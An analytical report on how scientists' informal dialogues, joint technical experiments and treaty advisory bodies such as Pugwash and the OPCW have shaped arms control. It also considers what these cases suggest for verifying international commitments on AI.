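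Gottstein and Matz list the test ban among five treaties for which, they say, Pugwash helped lay the groundwork. They give no evidence for the individual treaties, and the passage follows a quotation from Pugwash's own description of its work.

### Missile defence

The second case concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing them. Some American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe, for two reasons.

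Missile defence posed two dangers. The first was an arms race. If a country thinks its rival can intercept some of its missiles, its cheapest response is to build more of them. The second was a greater risk of war in a crisis. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. Against an all-out attack the defence is almost useless, because 700 warheads get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 700 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 300. Both sides would then have a reason to strike first, and each would know that the other had it too.

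Most Soviet experts found this argument strange. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so they did not accept that both sides were safer when neither could gain from going first. Protecting one's own cities also seemed obviously right. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defence at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was not.

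Less than five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each side two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Neither side could defend its whole territory. In 1974 the parties reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), based on interviews with Soviet scientists and policymakers and on archives in Moscow, is the main study of how Soviet policy changed. His best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964. By later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he had become more sympathetic. This account comes from two Americans who met him before and after, so it depends partly on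 the memories of people who had tried to persuade him.

Evangelista then traces several ways in which the argument could have reached the leadership:

- Soviet participants had personal or professional links to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Kosygin, and to members of the commission that handled arms control.
- At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them. The disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders.
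- Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group in December 1967.
- One regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB and could have reported to the leadership directly.

The Soviet government eventually defended the treaty with the same reasoning the American scientists had used. This shows that it had learned the argument, though it may have repeated it only because it knew this would appeal to the Americans.

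There is very little direct evidence of what scientists told Soviet leaders. In his commentary for Kraft and Sachse, Evangelista mentions an archival document from September 1972 in which Soviet Pugwash members assessed their own influence on US–Soviet negotiations. The document is valuable, but the members were reporting to their superiors on 15 years of work and had good reason to describe it as a success. Evangelista knew several of the American scientists before he began his research, and he makes modest claims for the few documents and interviews he had. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that private meetings and a complicated organisation make Pugwash difficult to study.

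Kubbig is more confident. He calls Pugwash and the Doty group an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised knowledge of a problem that governments need to solve. In his view, the two groups radically changed Moscow's position on missile defence. He also points out that the debates were always partly political, because physicists could assess whether a defence would work but not whether the two countries wanted to live with each other's deterrents.

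In his 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler places the decisive step earlier, in the United States, where a community of scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control. The US government adopted their thinking as its basis for negotiating with Moscow, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. If Adler is right, the experts' greatest success may have been in Washington. Soviet leaders would have had to deal with the argument in negotiations even if no Soviet scientist had ever heard it at Pugwash.

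### Would Soviet leaders have agreed anyway?

The researcher Rani Martin re-examined Evangelista's evidence to find out which common claims about Track 2 it supports. She had some reason to hope for a positive answer, since her mentor on the project had written an earlier report on such talks for Founders Pledge. Even so, her verdicts on the six claims are mixed:

| Claim about Track 2 | Martin's verdict | Her reasons |
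|---|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans had developed the argument before they presented it |
| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation changed his view, and others probably did too |
| They would not have changed them otherwise | Weak positive evidence | Soviet scientists had few other contacts with Americans, but some people in the Soviet Union came to oppose ABMs without Pugwash |
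| They pass ideas to governments and so change policy | Weak positive evidence | They had access to leaders, but there is almost no record of what they said |
| Shared information and relationships make each side more confident that the other will keep an agreement | None for information; strong for relationships | Scientists came to trust one another, though this probably did not spread to officials |
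| They advance solutions that both sides accept and that improve policy | Weak positive evidence | The treaty improved relations, but its direct effect on the arms race was probably small |

The fourth claim matters most, and here Martin considers two explanations about equally likely. In the first, Soviet advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success and would lose little by giving up a useless weapon, so they would have signed whether or not they believed that defences were dangerous. In the second, which is Evangelista's, many in Moscow still hoped that the technology would work, so the leaders needed another reason to give it up, which they found in the scientists' argument.

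Martin nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for Track 2. One reader fairly objected that this fits poorly with her even odds. If there is a 50% chance that the leaders would have agreed anyway, the chance that the scientists were decisive cannot be more than 50%. It must be somewhat lower, because the leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials, as Kosygin did from McNamara. Martin later replied with a narrower claim. She thinks Pugwash was needed to make the Soviet side enthusiastic about extensive limits, but that some treaty might have emerged from the bargaining without it.

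Other explanations account for different parts of what happened. Cost is closely related to technical failure, since a nationwide defence would have been enormously expensive and an opponent could overwhelm it more cheaply by adding warheads. Strategic parity helps to explain the timing. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so it could negotiate as an equal. It also had reason to fear that the Americans would build the better defence. Even without the scientists' influence, this explains why Moscow was willing to talk and why it might have wanted to restrict ABMs in particular.

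The official back channel between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, is a weaker explanation for Moscow's change of mind. In May 1971 the two men broke a deadlock over whether to limit defences alone or offensive missiles as well, but by then the Soviet side was the one asking for a separate agreement on defences. Kissinger and Dobrynin may still have been indispensable to the final deal.

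A doctoral researcher who studies arms control agreements pointed out that if Martin picked Pugwash because it is famous for succeeding, her study cannot show how often such talks succeed. Martin replied that she wanted to know how much Track 2 can achieve at its best. A few large successes may account for most of the value of such work, and Pugwash was also one of the largest and longest-running dialogues of its kind. That is a reasonable defence of the study, but a funder still cannot use it to estimate how likely a dialogue is to succeed.

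Pugwash's work on Germany is a useful comparison because the organisation was the same. In the early 1960s, scientists from East and West Germany met through Pugwash and wrote a joint paper, which was remarkable when their governments barely dealt with each other. The organisers hoped that the ideas would reach leaders in Bonn and East Berlin, but Kraft concludes in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse that nobody yet knows whether they did. Meanwhile, growing European influence on the agenda led to reports critical of the Western alliance. These drew sharp criticism in the United States and contributed to a crisis inside Pugwash by 1967.

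### What made influence possible, and what still holds for AI

Martin concludes that three things helped in the missile-defence case: Soviet participants had excellent access to their leaders, the scientists met often enough to trust one another, and the leaders already had other reasons to want an agreement. Kubbig similarly emphasises raising a subject at the right moment, lasting networks, and a strategy of looking for common interests.

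Experts on AI can gain access to leaders, but it is harder to combine that access with technical knowledge than it was at Pugwash. Many of the physicists there came from a field that governments had funded and organised for war, and some had worked on the bomb. AI researchers at private companies may never have met anyone responsible for nuclear forces. The retired officials who attend AI dialogues have those contacts but lack the technical knowledge, so a meeting probably needs both groups.

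Regular contact is possible if someone funds it. The Soviet delegation's leader needed several conversations before he took the American argument seriously, and the treaty came eight years later. A technical proposal on AI could be obsolete after that long, though a simple principle, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, would last better. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy. AI researchers in rival countries already read each other's papers and attend many of the same conferences, so a new dialogue would add less now than it did then. The main gap today is in discussions of military AI.

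Early drafts at the 2026 NPT review conference showed political interest in such a principle, but not enough to keep the wording in the text. The leaders of the early 1970s wanted an agreement, and limiting missile defence might have required them to give up little. AI, by contrast, looks useful to armed forces, and no major power has much reason to think that limiting it would mean giving up a failed technology.

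Each side could also check compliance with the ABM Treaty using its own satellites, because missile defences need large radars and fixed launch sites that satellites could count. Neither Martin's list nor Kubbig's includes this advantage. Soviet leaders did not have to trust American scientists, or even their own, to know whether Washington was complying. Satellites could not check a limit on military software in this way, even if experts persuaded both governments of the danger.

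## What do joint science programmes add to talk?

In a joint science programme, scientists from several countries do research or technical tests together to support arms control, sometimes on commission from a treaty body. A joint test adds data to the statements that governments mostly get from unofficial talks. If American and Soviet scientists record the same explosion on instruments that both have examined, neither side has to take the other's word for the explosion's size. Governments can also use joint tests to find out whether an inspection method works before they sign a treaty that depends on it.

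Closer seismic stations let a fixed number of on-site inspections cover a larger share of suspicious events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 500 small earthquakes a year, each about as strong as a small underground nuclear test. If distant stations cannot rule out an explosion in 10% of cases, 50 events remain suspicious. If closer stations reduce that share to 1%, only five do. With three on-site inspections a year, foreign inspectors could check three of the 50 suspicious events in the first case and three of the five in the second.

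In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and the dispute was partly about how many tremors would remain unexplained. Scientists at Pugwash had proposed sealed seismic stations to reduce that number, but nobody had tried one on Soviet soil, so each government could assume whatever error rate suited its position.

### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, 1986

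In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the main nuclear test site in each country. They planned three stations around Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three around the Nevada Test Site. American university seismologists started recording in Kazakhstan that July, with money from private donors. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, had got permission for them to work in a region normally closed to foreigners.

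Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985, so at first the scientists recorded earthquakes and background noise. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. Later that year the two teams set off and recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes. Even a small nuclear test of one kiloton is at least 50 times as powerful.

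The recordings showed that the hard rock under eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves very well. This mattered because the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of probably breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the tremors, but much of their experience came from Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves more. A tremor of a given strength therefore came from a smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Many seismologists had already argued this from recordings made abroad, and the new measurements supported them.

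The two governments then ran their own test, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case in which technical cooperation between enemies advanced arms control. Negotiators agreed on new inspection rules for the 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990.

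The NRDC project was non-governmental only on the American side, since the Soviet Academy belonged to the state. The project's influence is hard to separate from that of the change in Soviet policy that made it possible. In September 1986 Moscow accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in Europe, and the following year, under the INF Treaty, inspectors at its missile bases. The private experiment came before the official one, which might well have taken place without it. After July 1986, though, it was difficult for anyone in Washington to claim that the Soviet Union would never allow American instruments near its test site.

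### A warhead on the Black Sea, 1989

The same two organisations arranged a bolder experiment three years later. The superpowers were negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons but could not agree on cruise missiles launched from ships. A nuclear cruise missile can look just like a conventional one, and the US government maintained that nobody could verify a limit on the nuclear ones. The US Navy also refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

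In July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American scientists board the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta, while one of its cruise missiles carried a real nuclear warhead. The Americans placed a portable detector on the launch tube and measured the gamma rays coming through it. Different radioactive materials emit gamma rays of different energies, so the detector could identify what was inside. Soviet scientists tested their own equipment, including a neutron detector on a helicopter, which picked up the warhead from tens of metres away.

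Steve Fetter, Thomas Cochran and their colleagues published the American measurements in *Science* in 1990. They had found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, and estimated that their detector could probably have identified them from about four metres. They also concluded that such an inspection would not reveal the warhead's design details. Negotiators would have needed both findings to know whether the method could find a warhead and whether a navy could permit it without giving away secrets.

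The crew of the *Slava* cooperated with the test, and the scientists knew which tube to measure. A navy that wanted to cheat could shield a warhead or keep it elsewhere on the ship. To learn how often the method would fail, the scientists would have had to run further tests in which the host tried to deceive them.

Governments did not adopt the method for these missiles. In a side agreement to the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to declare how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles they planned to deploy, without inspections. Later that year, both countries announced that they would remove shorter-range nuclear weapons from their surface ships, again without agreed checks. The scientists had weakened a technical objection, but the US Navy had other reasons to keep inspectors off its ships.

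### Three worldwide tests before the test-ban treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts had a much clearer effect on a treaty. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group in 1976 to work out how countries could cooperate to detect nuclear tests. Governments appointed its members, so it was an official body, but many of them came from universities and seismological institutes. For most of the group's existence, there were no negotiations on a complete test ban for it to support.

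The group used the time to run three technical tests. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries sent basic measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of seismic waves, over a network that weather services used. In 1991 the stations exchanged full recordings, and four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, used them to locate events. This arrangement proved cumbersome, and the experts decided that a single centre would work better. From 1995 they tested one near Washington, with a core group of stations sending it data continuously and others supplying recordings on request.

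By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty's seismic network has the same basic design as the 1995 test, with one data centre, primary stations that transmit continuously, and auxiliary stations that send data on request. The negotiators could copy a system that was already running.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how well such systems have performed. The test-ban network now has about 300 stations, which pick up seismic waves, pressure waves and airborne particles. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, and Baker found no known case of a major failure. The group's two decades of work gave governments a working verification system, but the treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires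 have not ratified it.

### Practising disarmament without a treaty

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification is preparing for a disarmament treaty, though no country is negotiating one. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation that also helps run the US–China dialogue on nuclear security, announced the partnership in December 2014. More than 25 countries have taken part, some with nuclear weapons and most without. Although the Initiative helped found the partnership, officials and government laboratories do much of the technical work.

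The partnership has divided the dismantling of a warhead into 14 steps and studied what inspectors could check at each one. The main difficulty is confirming that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, in which a detector takes detailed readings inside a closed box, a simple computer compares them with an agreed standard, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the box leaks nothing else, and the inspectors have to be sure that the light does not turn green for every object. Designing and testing the box together gives both sides a chance to check it.

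France and Germany hosted exercises at a research centre in Jülich in 2019 and 2022, in which inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement. A radioactive source replaced the nuclear material. Such exercises can expose gaps in a procedure, but no nuclear-armed state has dismantled a real weapon under the partnership's rules. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers and did not stay. Their absence makes the partnership weaker than the *Slava* experiment, which involved both rivals, though only one warhead.

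### AI tools for chemical weapons inspectors

Joint science on AI has gone furthest where AI is a tool for inspectors. In July 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, launched an AI Research Challenge with money from the European Union and the United Kingdom. The OPCW (2024) invited researchers in all its member states to suggest how AI could help it carry out the treaty, and offered four one-year contracts of up to €65,000 each. OPCW staff and members of its Scientific Advisory Board, a standing group of outside scientists, judged the proposals, partly on whether the ideas could plausibly be used in future.

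The OPCW's home page carried a headline in spring 2025 about its work with four institutions. A blog post, *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025), names them in what appears to be a copy of the organisation's own announcement. Companion posts, such as *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), summarise what each team planned to do:

- The University of Alberta, in Canada, planned models that predict which compounds are toxic, so that the OPCW could recognise unfamiliar agents.
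- The Korea Military Academy planned a large collection of data on the properties of certain toxic chemicals, to make field missions safer and easier to plan.
- TNO, a Dutch research institute, planned models that identify banned or controlled chemicals automatically and extract clues to their origin.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's defence ministry, planned tools for comparing samples of chemical warfare agents by their chemical signatures.

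These teams worked for a treaty body under separate contracts. The programme was therefore joint in purpose and funding, but rivals did not work together or check each other's instruments. All four institutions are in countries allied with the United States, and two belong to their country's armed forces or defence ministry. Britain helped pay for the competition, and its own government laboratory won part of it. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) records the Director-General's view that the board members' involvement made the selection rigorous and impartial. That may be true, but a government accused of using chemical weapons would have obvious grounds to challenge evidence from a British military tool.

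The teams had to deliver their final reports by the end of 2025. That September, OPCW staff predicted in a note, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), that the finished projects would demonstrate the "technical feasibility" of using AI in the organisation's work. By October 2026 the OPCW had apparently not published the results, and there was no public sign that its inspectors had adopted any of the tools. Slides that the OPCW (2026) released in April list "Leverage OPCW AI Research Challenge outcomes" among the steps its working group on AI recommended. This suggests that the outcomes were worth following up, but it does not commit the OPCW to using them.

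Even a good tool may be difficult to use. The advisory board's report says that by April 2025 a separate group on chemical forensics had found that laboratories had too little reference data and their analysts had little experience with AI. Some laboratories could not use AI tools hosted on the internet because they handled sensitive information on closed computer systems. Board members also asked how such tools would stand up in court.

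The OPCW already has a better way to test new methods than a one-year contract. Its designated laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests before they may analyse samples for it. In November 2024 it had 30 such laboratories for environmental samples, in 25 countries. Between 2015 and 2023 the OPCW often added an optional forensic sample to these tests, and the participating laboratories improved, though fewer took part after 2020. It was also planning Icarus, a sample-matching exercise with realistic forensic questions.

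If laboratories in rival countries ran the same AI tool on the same samples, they could see for themselves how often it was wrong. The OPCW working group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), similarly calls for involving the designated laboratories and independently verifying claims about how well AI tools perform.

### Checking commitments about AI

A promise about AI itself is harder to verify, because inspectors have nothing like the neutron detector used under the INF Treaty. Baker looks for something physical that they could check instead. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

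In Baker's scheme, states would agree on rules for large training runs. One possible rule would require developers to stop training a model if it reaches a set score on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. States would declare where their advanced chips are, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show how developers had used them, ideally without exposing the data or the model.

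Baker argues that nuclear arms control has overcome obstacles of similar size. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. According to Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear inspections states already accept.

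The most important lesson that seems to carry over from the nuclear record to AI is to protect secrets, because companies and armies will refuse any inspection that could leak their models or data. In nuclear inspections, for example, an information barrier gives inspectors an answer without showing them the underlying readings. Baker calls for research on chip inspections that would protect secrets in the same way and be cheap and secure enough to use.

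The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors checked research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI that states could quickly extend in an emergency.

For decades, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would encourage the same kind of cheating.

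Baker's optimistic comparison holds only if governments and companies make the necessary preparations. Baker also expects states to spend less on verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they consider AI a lower security priority. Two years later, Bucknall and colleagues found that methods for verifying the use of computing power were still at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

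Even a perfect record of training would leave out much of what worries arms controllers. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, a rule based on large training runs will not cover them unless states keep lowering the threshold. The chips also cannot show whether an army has connected a model to its nuclear warning system. Checking that would mean looking inside military software, the kind of inspection states have been least willing to accept.

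### What rivals can study together

Joint research on these problems has risks that seismology did not. A better seismometer does not help anyone build a bomb, but work on AI safety can make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues examine four dangers of technical cooperation between rivals and how serious they would be in four areas of research. Cooperation could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help one side catch up with the other, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate damage.

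| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware, or a partner plants a hidden flaw | Better suited |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States bend the standards to their own advantage | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to develop harmful systems or tampers with it | More difficult |
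| Evaluation methods | Testing what a model can do | Partners learn how to get more out of their own models, or reveal security secrets | More difficult |

Verification research does well in this comparison because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. Checking a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular set of data need not reveal anything new, whereas finding out what data it used would. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

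Joint evaluation is more delicate because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that language models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built this instruction into some of their products. A partner who learned such a technique in a joint test could use it to improve its own models. Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also require knowledge that security services want to keep secret. Rivals could still work together on less sensitive tests, such as measuring how often a model gives false or biased answers.

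A hidden flaw in a shared verification tool would be especially damaging because the side that planted it could cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This might work well for software but would be harder for mechanisms inside advanced chips, because companies closely guard their chip designs.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Modern AI safety techniques will not always be as easy to explain without revealing how the systems they protect work.

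These rankings are the judgement of Bucknall and his co-authors, who did not test any of the methods and left the benefits of cooperation in each area for others to compare. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists. The paper cites one of those dialogues, in Venice, as a source of the idea of joint research on verification. They have an interest in finding areas where cooperation is safe. But their reasons are specific enough for a sceptical official to check, and they describe what could go wrong in the areas they favour.

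American and Chinese scientists do not appear to have publicly worked together to test any method of verifying AI commitments. They do cooperate on other research. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though Americans write most such papers without foreign colleagues. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models jointly, but their governments are allies and can share more.

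A modest first test could use small models instead of either country's best. An American team could train several on public data and declare which data it had used for each, making some of the declarations false. Unlike the crew of the *Slava*, it would be trying to cheat. A Chinese team would try to identify the false declarations, and then the teams would swap roles. Both governments would learn how often the method missed a false declaration and how often it wrongly flagged a true one.

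## How do treaty bodies use outside scientists to monitor AI?

Joint tests can show whether a particular inspection tool works, but a treaty organisation also has to know which new technologies deserve its attention. Its staff cannot follow every relevant field, so it asks outside scientists. The OPCW relies on its Scientific Advisory Board, and in 2025 it gave a separate group a year to study AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body, although its members decided in 2022 to develop one.

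### How scientific advice reaches governments

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve limited terms in a personal capacity. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says these rules help the board stay independent, and that an informal balance of regions and genders adds to its legitimacy. Some members are probably freer than others to disagree with their governments, but the board's reports do not commit any state.

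The board advises the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. At each session its members hear from staff, discuss new research and write a report that ends with recommendations. The Director-General then sends a written response to the Executive Council, a committee of member states that supervises the organisation. All 193 member states meet once a year. About every five years they hold a longer conference to review the treaty, and the board writes a separate report for it.

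The Director-General can carry out some recommendations without asking the member states. In May 2024, for example, the board discussed the effects of AI on chemistry and recommended a temporary working group on the subject (OPCW, 2024). By July the Director-General had told the Executive Council that he agreed (OPCW, 2024), and the group started work the following January. Governments must agree to recommendations that need a bigger budget or new inspection rules.

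### From early warnings to a working group

The board had noticed the trend long before 2024. In 2012 it pointed to the growth of shared chemical databases. In 2018 it devoted a section of a report to AI and large data sets, and recommended that the OPCW keep assessing these fields. The board acted on that advice with a two-day workshop in June 2022. In 2023 it advised the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely for both opportunities and risks.

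The pace picked up in April 2024, when the Director-General invited ten outside experts, two of them board members, to discuss what AI could do in chemistry. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with existential risks from AI, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. With ten experts, some of them academics, the meeting was a briefing by a few well-placed specialists and could not have represented the whole industry.

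That October the OPCW and Morocco held a global conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in Rabat. It drew 190 participants representing 46 member states, from governments, universities, the chemical industry and other organisations. The OPCW, as a co-host of the event, says the discussions met the conference's objectives "in full".

The OPCW's Director-General announced the working group in July 2024, three months before the Rabat conference, so the conference cannot have caused the decision. A September 2025 note, OPCW (2025), nevertheless describes the group as building on the momentum of the conference and earlier discussions. The conference may have influenced the group's agenda. Participants in Rabat stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits of AI, and the group later recommended two programmes to help them do so.

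### The working group's year

The group had 15 members from 14 countries, and its mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its members came from the board, universities, the armed forces, and technology and chemical companies. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the board chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. The European Union and the United States paid for its work, and China hosted one of its meetings. Few other activities on AI and arms control have had practical support from both the United States and China.

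The members divided into four subgroups. The first studied how AI helps chemists plan and automate the making of chemicals, and the second studied how to manage and protect data. The third covered predicting the properties of chemicals and combining readings from several sensors, and the fourth covered simulation and training. The subgroups' leaders came from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Austrian, Colonel Günter Povoden, had chaired the May 2024 session at which the board recommended creating the group.

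The group met informally online in January and held its first official meeting from 9 to 11 April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). In late June, members travelled to Shanghai for the second meeting, held at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and India (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). The third meeting took place in September at the OPCW's own chemistry and technology centre (OPCW, 2025). Members also met online between March and November, and a smaller team drafted the report in December.

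The group heard 26 presentations. Outside experts gave 13, members gave 10, and OPCW staff gave 3. The staff explained what inspectors need and what limits they work under. The report calls the outside speakers' contributions the main foundation for its recommendations.

Staff participation made the advice more practical, but it makes the group's influence harder to judge. Staff may have wanted some of the recommended tools before the group met. If so, the report mainly gave them outside support for a request they would have made anyway, though such support can still help when member states decide on a budget.

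All the members had to agree on the findings and recommendations. Governments find it hard to dismiss a unanimous report as one faction's opinion, but readers cannot see where the members disagreed or what they left out to reach agreement. At a UNIDIR meeting in August 2026, speakers with experience of advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent can be more useful to governments.

### What the group found

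Chemists already use AI to suggest molecules with particular properties, plan how to make them, and predict whether a reaction will work. Producing a chemical weapon used to require practical knowledge that came only with long experience. The group's March 2026 report concludes that AI tools can replace some of this knowledge and shorten the planning. Some of the tools are publicly available, with little or no check on who uses them.

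Planning is only one obstacle. The report also mentions access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains, none of which software alone provides. The same tools could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that are not yet on the treaty's lists.

The group also studied two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. RAND researchers identified 15 organisations that offer such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. These systems are still most common in advanced research, but suppliers are making them more standardised and easier to operate remotely.

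Cloud laboratories could change the signs governments use to recognise a weapons programme. The person who designs an experiment may be in a different country from the equipment, and may have less training than the work once required. However, every order to a cloud laboratory goes through a company that could refuse it.

The most immediate opportunity for the OPCW is probably in processing the declarations that member states must make about relevant chemicals and facilities, which arrive in several languages and formats. The group proposes software that would translate old and new declarations and turn them into searchable records. A human expert would review each record, and the system would keep the original and a log of every change.

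Suppose one country declares exporting 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical to a neighbour, while the neighbour declares importing 60. Software could find the mismatch among thousands of records, and an analyst would then have to determine whether the cause was a typing error, a difference in accounting rules or a missing 40 tonnes. The human review matters as much as the search, because the OPCW might question an innocent government if the software had misread the import figure.

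The group also sees uses for AI in reading the output of chemical detectors, studying satellite images before an inspection, and training inspectors in simulated emergencies. Much of what it says about AI-assisted chemistry and automated laboratories rests on published research and the presentations, which are enough to decide which developments to watch. The OPCW would need controlled tests to learn how much a particular AI model would help someone make a weapon, or how often a tool would mislead an inspector.

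### What it recommended

The report makes 16 recommendations in five areas. The last column lists what the OPCW would probably need in order to carry them out.

| Area | Main recommendations | What the OPCW would need |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | Keep assessing AI through staff reviews, expert meetings or small groups of board members; follow automated laboratories closely | Staff time and regular contact with developers |
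| Outreach | Keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for making chemicals and warn them about misuse; work with AI researchers, chemists and journals; agree on warning signs with member states | Cooperation from companies over which it has no authority |
| Verification | Build the system for declarations; look for other inspection tasks that AI could support; evaluate models that identify chemicals | New software, secure storage and independent tests |
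| Readiness and training | Hire data scientists and software engineers; build a secure chatbot for staff; train inspectors with simulations | Specialist posts and a larger technology budget |
| Capacity building | Teach member states to use AI safely and recognise misuse; pair countries that have advanced AI skills with others that are still developing them | Governments willing to share skills |

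There is a good case for more AI expertise at the OPCW, even though a working group on AI was likely to recommend more work on the subject, because the OPCW's staff mainly know chemistry and many of the important advances in AI come from outside that field.

For the same reason, the group wants the OPCW to have regular contact with developers. It recommends "systematic engagement" with leading companies and universities on automated laboratories, along with periodic technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. The OPCW would hear about new products earlier, and developers, many of whom may never have thought about the chemical weapons treaty, would learn how their products could undermine it.

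### Speed and access

The working group warned that no single assessment could remain sufficient. Its report came out almost two years after the expert meeting of April 2024 and about six months after the group's last full meeting. After such a delay, an assessment of what the best AI models can do might already be wrong, even though an assessment of a treaty or a laboratory method would still be current.

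The group's mandate then ended. The board continues, but its 25 members have to cover every science relevant to chemical weapons. The report does not specify whether staff, invited experts or a few board members should take over the monitoring of AI. The OPCW can therefore choose the cheapest arrangement, but no particular person is responsible yet. The 2018 advice was similarly general, and the workshop was not held until four years later.

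The OPCW is also poorly placed to learn about models that companies have not released. None of the report's 16 recommendations is for companies to let the OPCW test a model before release, and the report acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI. The report mentions the Frontier Model Forum, in which companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discuss chemical and other risks. The OPCW could get early warnings through contact with the forum, but only about what its members choose to share.

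Companies might have good reasons to share little with the OPCW. A detailed account of how a model could help make a chemical weapon is itself dangerous, and the OPCW's members include states that others accuse of using such weapons. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute may be a better route. They could test models under national secrecy rules and give the OPCW only a general warning. But a government would then decide what to tell the OPCW, and a rival government might not believe the warning.

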